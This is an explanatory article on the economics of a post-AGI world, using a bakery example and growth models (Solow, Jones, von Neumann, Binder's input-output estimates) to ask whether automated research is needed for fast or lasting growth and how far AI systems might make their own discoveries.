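# Automated research in a post-AGI economy: is it needed, and will AI make its own discoveries?

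## The two questions and the terms they use

Automated research means using AI systems to find new knowledge or methods, which until recently only people did. Economists and AI researchers discuss it as part of a larger prospect, in which AI and robots do nearly all the work that people do now. This raises two linked questions. The first is whether, if machines can already make everything, including more machines, the economy also needs machines that do research, or whether automated farms, factories and offices are enough. The second is whether AI systems will make discoveries of their own, and how far that can go.

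Discussions of both questions usually start with artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of what growth theory implies about AI, defines AGI as AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. The economy also depends on physical tasks, such as installing a kitchen sink, so a post-AGI economy, in which machines do nearly all present-day work, needs capable robots as well.

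Research is also cognitive work, at least in large part, so a system that could not do it would fall short of AGI by this definition. This leaves open what systems short of AGI will discover, and whether systems beyond it will discover things that no human would. The definition sets the bar at the skilled professional. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term artificial superintelligence for a much more advanced system, one more capable than large organisations of people.

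### Making things and finding things out

In a bakery, automated production means that robots bake bread from a known recipe and build more ovens, while automated research means that an AI system discovers that a different yeast makes dough rise in half the time. Trammell and Korinek make the same distinction for the whole economy, where automating production lets machines copy themselves and automating research lets them improve themselves.

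Only one bakery can use an oven at a time, but every bakery in the world can use the yeast result at once, and one baker's use of it takes nothing from the others. Economists call such a good non-rival.

A baker who notices that the left side of the oven runs hot and starts turning the trays has raised output without doing research in the usual sense. Economists call productivity gains that come from producing "learning by doing". Official statistics define research and development (R&D) more narrowly, as creative work that people do to add to the stock of knowledge and so to develop new products or improve old ones.

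### Capital, productivity and substitution

Suppose the bakery has ten bakers and ten ovens and bakes 1,000 loaves a day. The owner buys ten more ovens and hires nobody, and output rises to 1,260 loaves. This is capital deepening, which means more machines, buildings and equipment per worker. Each further ten ovens add less. If output is proportional to the cube root of the number of ovens, which fits the 33% of income that Trammell and Korinek attribute to capital today, the next ten add about 180 loaves and the ten after that about 145.

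Now suppose the owner keeps the original ten bakers and ten ovens, switches to the faster yeast, and again gets 1,260 loaves. The inputs are the same as before, so a statistician would assign the whole gain to total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook, the official American guide to these measures, sets out the arithmetic, which goes back to the economist Robert Solow:

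TFP growth = output growth − (capital's weight × capital growth) − (labour's weight × labour growth)

Each weight is that input's share of total income. The formula can be rearranged to split growth in output per hour into capital deepening, a more skilled workforce and TFP. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) release, output per hour in American private business outside farming grew 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points, workforce skills 0.3 and TFP 1.0.

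TFP is a leftover, not a measure of research. It includes the effects of new technology, but also those of better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources to better uses. The Bureau also treats companies' R&D as a capital asset, like an oven, so it counts part of the gain from research under capital deepening instead.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour, and firms respond by using 0.7% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.7. In their guide for non-economists, Trammell and Korinek (2020) use shoes to illustrate the bottom of the scale. A left shoe can't replace a right shoe, so the elasticity is zero and spare left shoes add nothing. At the top of the scale, two inputs are interchangeable.

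When the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is below one, the scarcer input caps output however much of the other is added, whereas above one, adding more of the plentiful input can keep output growing by itself. The table shows the effect of adding machines while labour stays fixed at one unit. It uses the standard formula Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where Y is output, K is machines, L is labour, and ρ is the elasticity minus one, divided by the elasticity. Output starts at 1.

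| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the machines | With 100 times | With 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (left and right shoes) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
| Unlimited (interchangeable) | 5.5 | 50.5 | 500.5 |

The row for 0.7 is the realistic one at present, because it uses an estimate for American manufacturing that Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites. At 0.7, output never rises much above five times its starting level, even with infinitely many machines. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital is a poor replacement for labour in the United States. The intuition is that a third hammer isn't much use to somebody with two hands. A robot, however, can use the hammer itself.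 Growth economists care about AGI because it could raise the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour above one for the first time.

The elasticity of substitution can describe tasks as well as inputs. If a bakery can't skip mixing, rising or baking, a mixer that runs a hundred times faster still leaves everyone waiting for the dough to rise. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such tasks weak links. The elasticity of substitution between them is below one, so the slowest limits the whole. The idea comes partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 after a rubber seal failed, as *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) recounts. One of the main disagreements among economists is whether full automation removes the weak links or only moves them elsewhere.

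### Three senses of "needed"

Whether a post-AGI economy needs automated research depends on what it would need it for.

A post-AGI economy might need automated research to grow fast. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics and the computer, so "fast" here means well above that. Economists use "explosive growth" for a stronger case, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. An economy growing 10% every year is growing fast but not explosively. One that grows 10% this year, 15% next year and 25% the year after would be growing explosively if the pattern continued.

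A post-AGI economy might need automated research for growth that lasts, which is a separate matter from how fast it grows. An economy that grows 10% a year for 25 years and then stops ends up about 11 times its original size. One that grows 2% a year reaches that size after about 120 years and continues to grow. Two people using the same model can therefore reasonably give opposite answers about whether research is needed, if one is asking about the next few decades and the other about the next few centuries.

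A post-AGI economy might also need automated research to make lives better, which measured growth can miss. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives an example with two goods. At first people consume only food, and the quantity of food grows 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows 1% a year. People who have plenty to eat care less and less about extra food, so their spending shifts towards music, and measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%. Yet the invention has made their lives better, because they have as much food as they would have had without it, and music too.

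Trammell's point is about how statisticians add up goods, but a more direct version is that no number of extra pharmacies can dispense a drug that nobody has found. Conversable Economist, the blog of the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, suggests that health gains from AI-based research may matter more to people than the research's effect on total output. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects more broadly that growth models that count only consumption, utility or survival leave much of a good post-AGI life unspecified.

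So the answer may differ between the three. One could consistently hold that self-copying machines would bring fast growth without any research, that the growth would eventually stall without research, and that most of what people would value in that future depends on research from the first day. An economy could also need research without needing machines to do it, since human scientists would still be around. The case for automating research therefore has to rest on people being too few or too slow, or on machines finding things that people can't.

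### How much of the research the AI does

Research has stages, and AI can do some of them without doing others. In the bakery whose bread goes stale in two days, somebody has to decide that staleness is the problem worth working on, rather than the price of flour. Somebody has to come up with a hypothesis, for example that a certain enzyme slows the process. The experiment compares batches made with and without the enzyme. Checking means having the experiment repeated with other flour, in another oven, and preferably by another person. Interpretation means working out what the result implies about starch in general, and what to try next. In mathematics a proof takes the place of the experiment, and checking can be unusually reliable, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language.

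An AI system can take part in these stages to three broad degrees. As a tool, it does one limited task on request, such as searching the literature or fitting a curve, and people do the rest. As a collaborator, it handles several stages and may work unsupervised for a while, but people set the question and judge the answer. As an autonomous researcher, it does most of the stages with little human direction, and a new result it reaches this way is called an autonomous discovery.

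Published scales divide the range more finely. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) starts with simple tools, such as ChatGPT used as a text assistant, and then moves to assistants that gather information and run simulations under human supervision. In *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), the automated research assistant runs whole sequences of experiments or analyses, but a human supplies the hypothesis and takes back control when the job is done. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six levels, from 0 (an ordinary computational tool) to 5 (a system that independently picks important problems and invents new concepts and methods). A level 3 system chooses and runs its own experiments and learns from them, but only to answer a question that people have set. Whether it counts as autonomous depends on how much of the discovery came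 from asking the question.

None of these scales measures how valuable a result is. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* says that a Level 3 system might find something important while a Level 5 system produces work that is trivial or wrong. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, only worked on a problem that people chose, and its development still earned a share of a Nobel Prize.

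The ambition to automate research is older than current AI. *A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) begins with DENDRAL, a program that grew out of a 1965 meeting at Stanford between the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. It used rules supplied by chemists to propose molecular structures that would fit the readings from a mass spectrometer. BACON, by Herbert Simon, Patrick Langley and others, worked on the hypothesis stage and recovered known laws from data, including Kepler's third law. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues at Aberystwyth University reported on Adam, a "robot scientist" that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, designed experiments to test them and ran them with laboratory robots. Human scientists then confirmed its conclusions. Adam did almost the whole research cycle, but in one narrow area of biology that people had chosen.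 Genewein and colleagues list what AI has done since, including finding faster ways to multiply matrices and a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down.

### The main positions

On the economic question, Trammell and Korinek argue that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, argues that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy. By its account, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI instead see scientific progress as the main source of that value.

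In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects weak links to delay large gains until machines have taken over the vast majority of those links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concerns a narrower loop, in which AI fully automates AI research and so accelerates its own progress.

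On discovery, *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) describes AI as already changing from a research tool into a producer of original scientific knowledge. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect AI to take over large-scale exploration and execution while people remain central to framing problems and judging results. Jones similarly observes that computers now invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which ones to invert. Genewein and colleagues think nobody can rule out that AI progress will keep accelerating past human level, with breakthroughs in many fields arriving one after another.

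## How an economy grows when machines do the work and technology stands still

The earlier bakery has ten bakers and ten ovens, and its output rises with the cube root of the number of ovens. The owner spends a fifth of the bakery's income on new ovens, and one oven in twenty wears out each year. In the first year, the bakery buys two ovens and loses half of one. By the time it has 80 ovens, it bakes 2,000 loaves a day instead of 1,000, and a fifth of its income buys four ovens a year. But four of the 80 ovens now wear out each year, so the bakery stops growing.

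Robert Solow built this reasoning into a model of whole economies in the 1950s:

yearly change in machines = (share of output reinvested × output) − (rate of wear × machines)

Wear rises in proportion to the number of machines, but output rises more slowly because the same workers have to run all of them. Eventually, replacing worn machines uses up all the savings and growth stops. Saving more only lets the economy get larger before that happens. An owner who reinvested two-fifths of income would reach about 226 ovens and 2,830 loaves before growth ended. Trammell and Korinek attribute the steady growth of rich countries since the Industrial Revolution to technology that makes each worker more effective, which raises output in the same way as adding workers. So in an economy that depends on people, lasting growth in income per person requires new knowledge.

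The bakery could also grow by adding an identical second bakery. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate about AI and explosive growth, includes the standard argument that doubling every input should double output, since anyone can set up an identical copy of an existing process. A second bakery with its own ten ovens and ten bakers would bake another 1,000 loaves. This kind of growth has always been limited because nobody could manufacture bakers.

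### When the bakers are machines too

Trammell and Korinek begin with the simplest case of automated production, in which machines and people are interchangeable:

Y = AK + BL

Here K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker produces in a year. If output consists of machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The workers' contribution stays the same while the machines' contribution grows, so before long nearly all output comes from machines, and

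growth rate = (share of output reinvested × A) − rate of wear

The formula no longer includes the number of machines. The millionth machine adds as much as the tenth did, so growth doesn't slow as machines accumulate.

Suppose each machine builds one new machine a year and a fifth of all machines wear out annually. If all output is reinvested, the stock grows at a rate of 0.8 a year. Dividing 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the growth rate gives the doubling time, here 0.87 years, or about 10 months. Now suppose people consume half of what is left after replacing the worn-out machines. The reinvested share of output falls to 0.6 and the growth rate to 0.4, so the stock and consumption both double about every 21 months.

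This growth is very fast but not explosive. It would be explosive only if A rose, meaning that research made machines better at building machines.

Machines can keep accumulating indefinitely even if they are imperfect replacements for people. In the opening section's table of substitution elasticities, a thousand times as many machines produced 266 times the output at an elasticity of 2. Output per machine fell to about 0.27 of its starting level, and it never falls below 0.25, however many machines are added. Accumulation continues as long as that minimum is high enough to cover wear. At an elasticity of 0.7 there is no such minimum, and output per machine keeps falling toward zero.

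Consumption can grow quickly even if some industries don't automate. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines build machines unaided, but making consumer goods still takes people. If machines and people contribute to consumer goods in the bakery's cube-root proportions, consumption grows a third as fast as the machine stock. With machines growing at 0.4 a year, consumption grows at about 0.13 a year and doubles roughly every five years. If machines are a poor replacement for people in consumer goods, as they are across the economy today, consumption grows only at the slow pace of technology, even as factories multiply.

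The effect on workers is less clear than the effect on output. If workers and machines are interchangeable, the labour share of income, BL/(AK + BL), goes to zero, but wages stay constant because each worker still produces B. If they differ slightly, wages rise because each makes the other more productive.

Land and minerals complicate this. Nobody can manufacture more land, so it limits growth as the ten bakers did in Solow's model, and with unchanging technology growth must eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek say that natural resources earn under 5% of income and that this share is not appreciably rising. If the share stays fixed at 5%, output is proportional to machines to the power 0.95, and each doubling of the machine stock lowers output per machine by only about 3%. In the example above, with everything reinvested, growth slows from 0.8 a year to about 0.5 after the stock has grown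 a thousandfold. It reaches zero when there are 95 trillion times as many machines as at the start. With the bakery's exponent of one-third, growth would stop at 11 times the starting stock.

This also answers a criticism in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), which describes the machine-only model as balanced on a knife edge because diminishing returns eventually set in if the exponent on capital is even slightly below one. That is true, but at 0.95 they set in so late that the model would fail for other reasons first. The calculation depends on resources keeping their small share of income, which requires machines to substitute for resources fairly easily. If they can't, the ceiling is much lower.

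Trammell and Korinek also work out that, with fixed resources, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by resources' share of income. Progress of 1% a year gives about 1.5% growth when machines earn a third of income and 20% when they earn 95%. So an automated economy with fixed resources does need new knowledge to grow forever, but it gets far more growth from the same rate of progress.

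The speed of growth depends on A. Trammell and Korinek say that growth would be rapid unless saving is negligible or machines copy themselves very slowly. Their theory can't rule out slow copying, and measuring the speed of copying takes data on what factories use.

### What the industrial tables imply

In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief began recording what each industry buys from the others. American officials still compile these input-output tables, and the latest detailed set describes 2017. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, might show how much electricity, ore and machining a dollar of aluminium requires. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

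A two-industry economy shows how such tables yield a growth rate. Suppose a machine contains two tonnes of steel, a machine in a steelworks makes four tonnes a year, and a machine in a tool factory makes two new machines a year. If 100 machines are split evenly between the two industries, the steelworks produce 200 tonnes a year, exactly what the tool factories need to build 100 machines. If 20 old machines wear out over the year, the stock grows by 80%. With 80 machines in steel and 20 in tools, the tool factories can build only 40 machines, most of the steel goes to waste, and the stock grows by 20%.

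Finding the best split therefore also gives the best growth rate, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find both for an economy with any number of goods. The resulting rate is the fastest at which all the industries can grow in step if nobody consumes anything.

Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this to the United States. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, published the full calculation, which covers 398 industries, earlier that year as *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*. He assumes that AI and robots can replace every worker and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. Each industry's output has to cover what other industries use up, the replacement of worn-out equipment, and new equipment for growth. He sets consumption and foreign trade to zero and solves for the growth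 rate.

Binder then adds the cost of the machines that replace workers. He assumes a humanoid robot costs $30,000, which is well below today's prices but plausible if factories build robots in volumes similar to cars. A robot working nearly round the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Computing costs even less per worker replaced. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that a million billion calculations a second are enough to match a human brain, which means one $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, replaces over a hundred workers.

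The table gives Binder's growth rates, compounded continuously, so 0.56 means output rises 75% in a year. The fifth column starts from the third and adds higher mining costs, a switch away from fossil fuels, and average waits of one month for equipment and six for buildings. The last column also accounts for people consuming part of the output, using a standard economic model of saving.

| How hard plants run | Free labour | Robots and computing at expected cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost | Expected cost, with resource costs and delays | Same, with consumption |
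| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Round the clock, with normal stoppages | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Every hour of the year | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

Binder thinks a robot economy would grow at a rate somewhere between the last two rows, doubling every 9 to 14 months if all output is reinvested, or every 15 to 26 months if some is consumed.

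Including the cost of robots and computing barely changes the doubling time if they cost what is expected. At ten times that cost, the doubling time at today's plant use rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. Binder's essay says a tenfold increase would make no significant difference, which understates the effect in his own table. Computing could cost even more than the tenfold case allows, because Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude.

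By contrast, *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* argues that assuming production methods stay as they were in 2017 makes the estimate too low, even without new inventions. Companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low, so they saved on workers and bought equipment that lasts for decades. Factories also contain many things needed only because people work there. An automated economy could remove these and bring average plants up to the standard of the best existing ones.

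Other estimates vary. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, also conclude that automated industry could copy itself about once a year with current physical technology. A model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh gives much slower growth. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), growth in their main AGI scenario rises from about 2% to 18% a year over 20 years of automation and then stays there, so the economy doubles roughly every four years. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Korinek and Suh describe a whole economy that goes on consuming, whereas Binder's maximum describes one that makes almost nothing except the means to make more. Binder also counts physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because prices would change too much for the conversion to mean anything.

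### Getting there from today's economy

The American economy resembles the badly split economy with 80 machines in steel, except that its surplus is in shops, offices and houses. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output now, compared with 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The shares for primary metals are 0.6% and 6.7%, and those for construction are 4.7% and 19.5%.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* models the shift with 71 industries, keeping consumption at today's level so that nobody gets poorer. It tracks energy production because everything needs energy and it is the slowest essential industry to expand. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Energy grows more slowly because it starts large and power stations need a lot of capital.

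If plants run as they do today, energy output doubles after 4.3 years, again by year 6.2 and again by year 7.7. If they run round the clock, it doubles by years 2.4, 3.8 and 4.9. In a more realistic version, where plants run round the clock, half of output is saved and new capital takes half a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3 more. Tearing down existing buildings for parts saves a few months at most, because people are using most of them and parts from a house are of little use in building a steelworks.

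Binder also does a simpler calculation in which investors put a fixed share of national income into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13%, roughly what Americans now invest in physical capital, the whole economy doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Because the sector's growth compounds, a country could be very hesitant to invest in automation and still not delay the doubling by much.

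These calculations start from the day machines can do everything, and Binder does not claim to know when that will be. He says economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen, which may be right but is a claim about technology. The person who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same point as a criticism, that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is.

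### Chips, robots and building time

Every automated worker needs computing power, and Fortune (2026) reports that chip production already can't keep up with demand. A new factory can cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, and chipmakers are wary of expanding because they would bear the loss if demand collapsed. On cost, though, Binder's fastest-growing economy could afford to pay far more for data centres, which account for only 0.5% of its output.

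That doesn't settle the matter, because the worry is about time, and extra money may not get a chip factory running much sooner. Binder's tables also group the most advanced chips with ordinary ones, so a shortage of advanced chips wouldn't show up in them.

Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips installed by early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual workers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, and three more years at that pace would bring it to around 120 million. However, some of the past growth came from better chip designs, which would not be possible if technology stood still. Chips could well limit growth in the first few years, particularly if AI turns out to need much more computing than the brain does.

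The robots also have to be built. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The scarcest part is the high-precision reducer, a gear assembly that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing reducer output would support about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Binder's model has more than 20 million robots in service around year four, which would need production at or above the optimistic end of that range. But Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories throughout, and they leave out robots that build robots.

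Past emergencies give a sense of how fast production can physically grow. In the Second World War, growth in American tank production rose from 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold a year. Synthetic rubber production grew 4.7-fold a year, but even with government money, building that industry from almost nothing took four years.

Factories take time to build, and this delay matters more in an economy that doubles every year, because materials tied up for two years could otherwise have more than doubled. Binder finds that the growth rate is 0.79 with no delays and round-the-clock plants. It falls to 0.68 if building materials wait an average of six months to become useful, and to 0.49 if they wait two years. The average wait is about half the construction time, since builders install the last materials just before opening. Denain and Rivière report that factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China,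 with six to nine possible, and two years or more in most Western countries. By Binder's figures, an economy building at Western speeds would still double in a little over a year.

### Oil, ores and customers

Miners dig the best deposits first, so each tonne takes more work to extract as the economy grows. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per unit of output, and iron mines about 1.5 times. Together these increases cut the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small industry.

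Oil is a bigger problem. We have already used roughly half of all recoverable oil, and building a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the rest. If oil and gas needed five times as much capital per unit of output, growth with plants running around the clock would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. If they needed twenty times as much, it would fall to 0.23. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would do catastrophic damage to the climate.

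Binder's solution is to electrify everything. At the costs expected for 2030, he finds a growth rate of 0.45 a year with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, and 0.50 with nuclear power. The solar figure is too high, because four hours of storage wouldn't get a solar grid through a winter night. The nuclear figure doesn't have that problem, and it still implies that the economy doubles in about 17 months.

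The Foundation for American Innovation essay raises a different objection, that somebody has to want all this output. If the owners of capital spent their whole income on more capital, it argues, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the country would fill up with the equivalent of China's empty cities. Even rich people have only so many hours to enjoy things, and the essay gives the example of the entertainer Jay Leno, who owns far more cars than he can drive.

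Binder answers that people are nowhere near that point. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Nobody has to put off consuming until the end, since consumption also doubles every 20 months in an economy that reinvests half its output. He also points to rivalry between countries. If two countries start out equal, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has twice the industrial output after two years. A government worried about its neighbour might therefore keep building long after its citizens have enough. So the objection has little force against the first tenfold expansion. It has more after that, when growth would depend on whether the machines' owners want something that takes ever more machines.

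### The tasks that stay human

Suppose machines can do 19 out of 20 tasks and people still have to do the last one. Binder says this would limit output less than one might think, because everyone who used to do the other 19 can move to the last one. Output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short.

Trammell and Korinek's task model gives a ceiling of the same kind, even with unlimited machines:

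highest output ÷ output with people doing everything = (1 ÷ human share of tasks)^(1 ÷ (1 − elasticity between tasks))

When no task can make up for another, the elasticity is zero and the ceiling is 20-fold, as Binder says. If the elasticity is 0.5, the ceiling is 400-fold. Both ceilings depend on the optimistic assumption that a lorry driver can become whatever the last task requires, such as a surgeon or a judge. Growing 20-fold takes only a little over four doublings, which could happen within a decade at Binder's speeds.

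Binder expects that by then somebody will have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks, which would take research. His calculation requires no research if machines can do everything from the start, but otherwise his reply depends on research going on alongside production.

The last tasks to be automated might make up more than one in 20. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds this into a growth model in which physical tasks need vastly more computing than cognitive ones. In its example, machines take over cognitive work after about 11 years and physical work after 92. For the roughly 80 years in between, the economy's growth rate would be a weighted average of the growth rates of computing, which is high, and of the human workforce, which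 is close to zero.

The 92 years appear to rest on a mistake in units. The paper starts from world AI capacity of 10²² calculations a year, but a single server in Binder's estimate does nearly a hundred times that. Trammell and Korinek's figures for Nvidia chips work out at about 10²² a second. If capacity starts there and the paper's other assumptions are kept, including growth in computing of 20% a year, machines take over physical work after about six years. The general point still holds, since nobody knows how much computing a machine would need to do a good plumber's work, but the example is not evidence for a long delay.

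For the next few years, partial automation is the relevant case. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy to 2030, assuming that AI does only cognitive work and robotics doesn't advance rapidly. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 and lets the supply of capital adjust slowly. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year, which is several times the usual American rate but much slower than doubling every year or two. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, because people can't easily move to the remaining jobs.

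## What automated research adds in the growth models

An economy of self-copying machines could double every year or two without any new technology, and it would slow down only as land and minerals ran short. To work out what automated research would add, economists need a rule that turns research into technical progress. The usual one goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, and economists call it the ideas production function:

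growth rate of technology = constant × (number of researchers)^λ × (level of technology)^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If a bakery puts twenty people instead of ten on the search for a better yeast, they won't find one in half the time, because some will test the same strains. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Finding a better yeast is easy for the first person who tries, but the thousandth has to improve on everything the others found.

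*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β. With those values, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 68%. Doubling the level of technology, with the same researchers, cuts the speed of progress to about a fifth. The number of researchers therefore has to keep growing just to keep progress steady, and the two effects balance when

growth rate of technology = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of the number of researchers

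Trammell and Korinek take their value for this ratio from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated it in 2020 at about one third for the whole economy. At one third, doubling the level of technology takes eight times as many researchers. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, partly because a growing share of the population went into research. That share can't rise forever, and once it stops rising, the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population.

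The ratio λ/β varies a lot between industries. Chips have improved about five times as fast as the chip research workforce has grown, which implies a ratio of about 5 if chip research hasn't borrowed much from other fields. For AI software the ratio seems to be somewhat above 1. Bloom's method can't separate the two exponents, because a ratio of one third fits λ = 1 and β = 3 as well as λ = 0.01 and β = 0.03.

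### Machines that only do research

Suppose AI can do all research, but people still have to do the baking, building and driving. Output then rises with the level of technology and the number of workers, and the stock of machines, including the ones that run the AI researchers, rises in line with output. Trammell and Korinek put this machine stock into the ideas production function in place of human researchers. Writing A for the level of technology and L for the number of workers, they get

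growth rate of A = constant × A^(−β) × (A × L)^λ = constant × A^(λ−β) × L^λ

When research is automated, better technology leads to more researchers, which makes up for some of the increasing difficulty of research. The steady rate of technical progress becomes λ ÷ (β − λ) times population growth. With λ = 1 and β = 3, that is half of population growth, compared with one third when people do the research. If the population grows 1% a year, automating research raises long-run technical progress from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. If the population is constant, progress still slows towards zero. Growth explodes only if λ is larger than β.

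That is a small gain for such a large change, but the economy would probably get a burst of much faster progress on the way there. The 10 million virtual workers in Trammell and Korinek's estimate are about as many as all the human researchers in the world. If they all did research and their number kept doubling every ten months, technology would be about 36% better after five years instead of 6%, assuming λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and normal progress of 1.25% a year. There is also room to pay for more, since spending on information processing equipment is under 2% of American GDP.

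*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projects a much larger burst. It finds that if the number of effective researchers grows fivefold each year for a decade after AI matches human research effort, productivity ends up around 50 times higher, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Solving the formula with the same values gives closer to 33 times, or about 280 years, which hardly changes the conclusion. A bigger problem is that the projection requires λ to stay at 0.75 while the number of researchers grows ten-million-fold.

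Trammell and Korinek think the temporary acceleration could also become permanent. Machines that can do all production work are possible in principle, and faster research would bring them sooner. Production would then be automated as well as research.

Machine research might also have a higher ratio than human research. A company that spends more on AI could build one larger system instead of hiring more people, whose separate brains communicate slowly. A larger system might also combine more existing ideas than a person can hold in mind at once. And the average ability of human researchers has probably fallen as more people have gone into research, whereas a lab could keep adding copies of its best model without lowering average ability. According to Trammell and Korinek, Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu put the ratio at about three fifths after correcting for the fall in average ability. At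 that ratio, automating research alone would give a long-run rate of progress 1.5 times the rate of population growth. That is three times the earlier figure, but progress would still depend on population growth.

Trammell and Korinek also give a reason for less optimism. Some knowledge comes only from doing things, so even a large number of brilliant AI researchers might run out of new information if the rest of the economy wasn't producing any. The size of the economy would then limit research, even with unlimited computing power.

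### Machines that do everything

When machines do both jobs, technology and the machine stock feed each other. Let output be proportional to A × K^α, where K is the number of machines and α is the exponent on them, which was one third in the bakery. If the economy reinvests a steady share of its output, the machine stock eventually settles in proportion to output, and so

K is proportional to A^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

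When machines also do the research, K^λ replaces the researcher term in the ideas production function, and the growth rate of technology becomes proportional to A^(λ ÷ (1 − α) − β). If that exponent is positive, growth speeds up as technology improves, so the condition for explosive growth is λ ÷ (1 − α) > β, or equivalently λ ÷ β > 1 − α. The table shows what this condition requires.

| What machines do in production | Exponent on machines (α) | Ratio λ ÷ β needed for explosive growth |
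| --- | --- | --- |
| Only useful with workers, like left shoes with right shoes | 0, in effect | Above 1 |
| As much as in the bakery | 0.33 | Above 0.67 |
| All the work, with land and minerals earning 5% of income | 0.95 | Above 0.05 |
| All the work, with no limit from land or minerals | 1 | Anything above 0 |

Bloom's one third and the more generous three fifths are both below the value required in the top two rows, but far above the value required in the bottom two. Whether automated research sets off an explosion therefore depends much more on whether machines can also do the production than on how good the research is.

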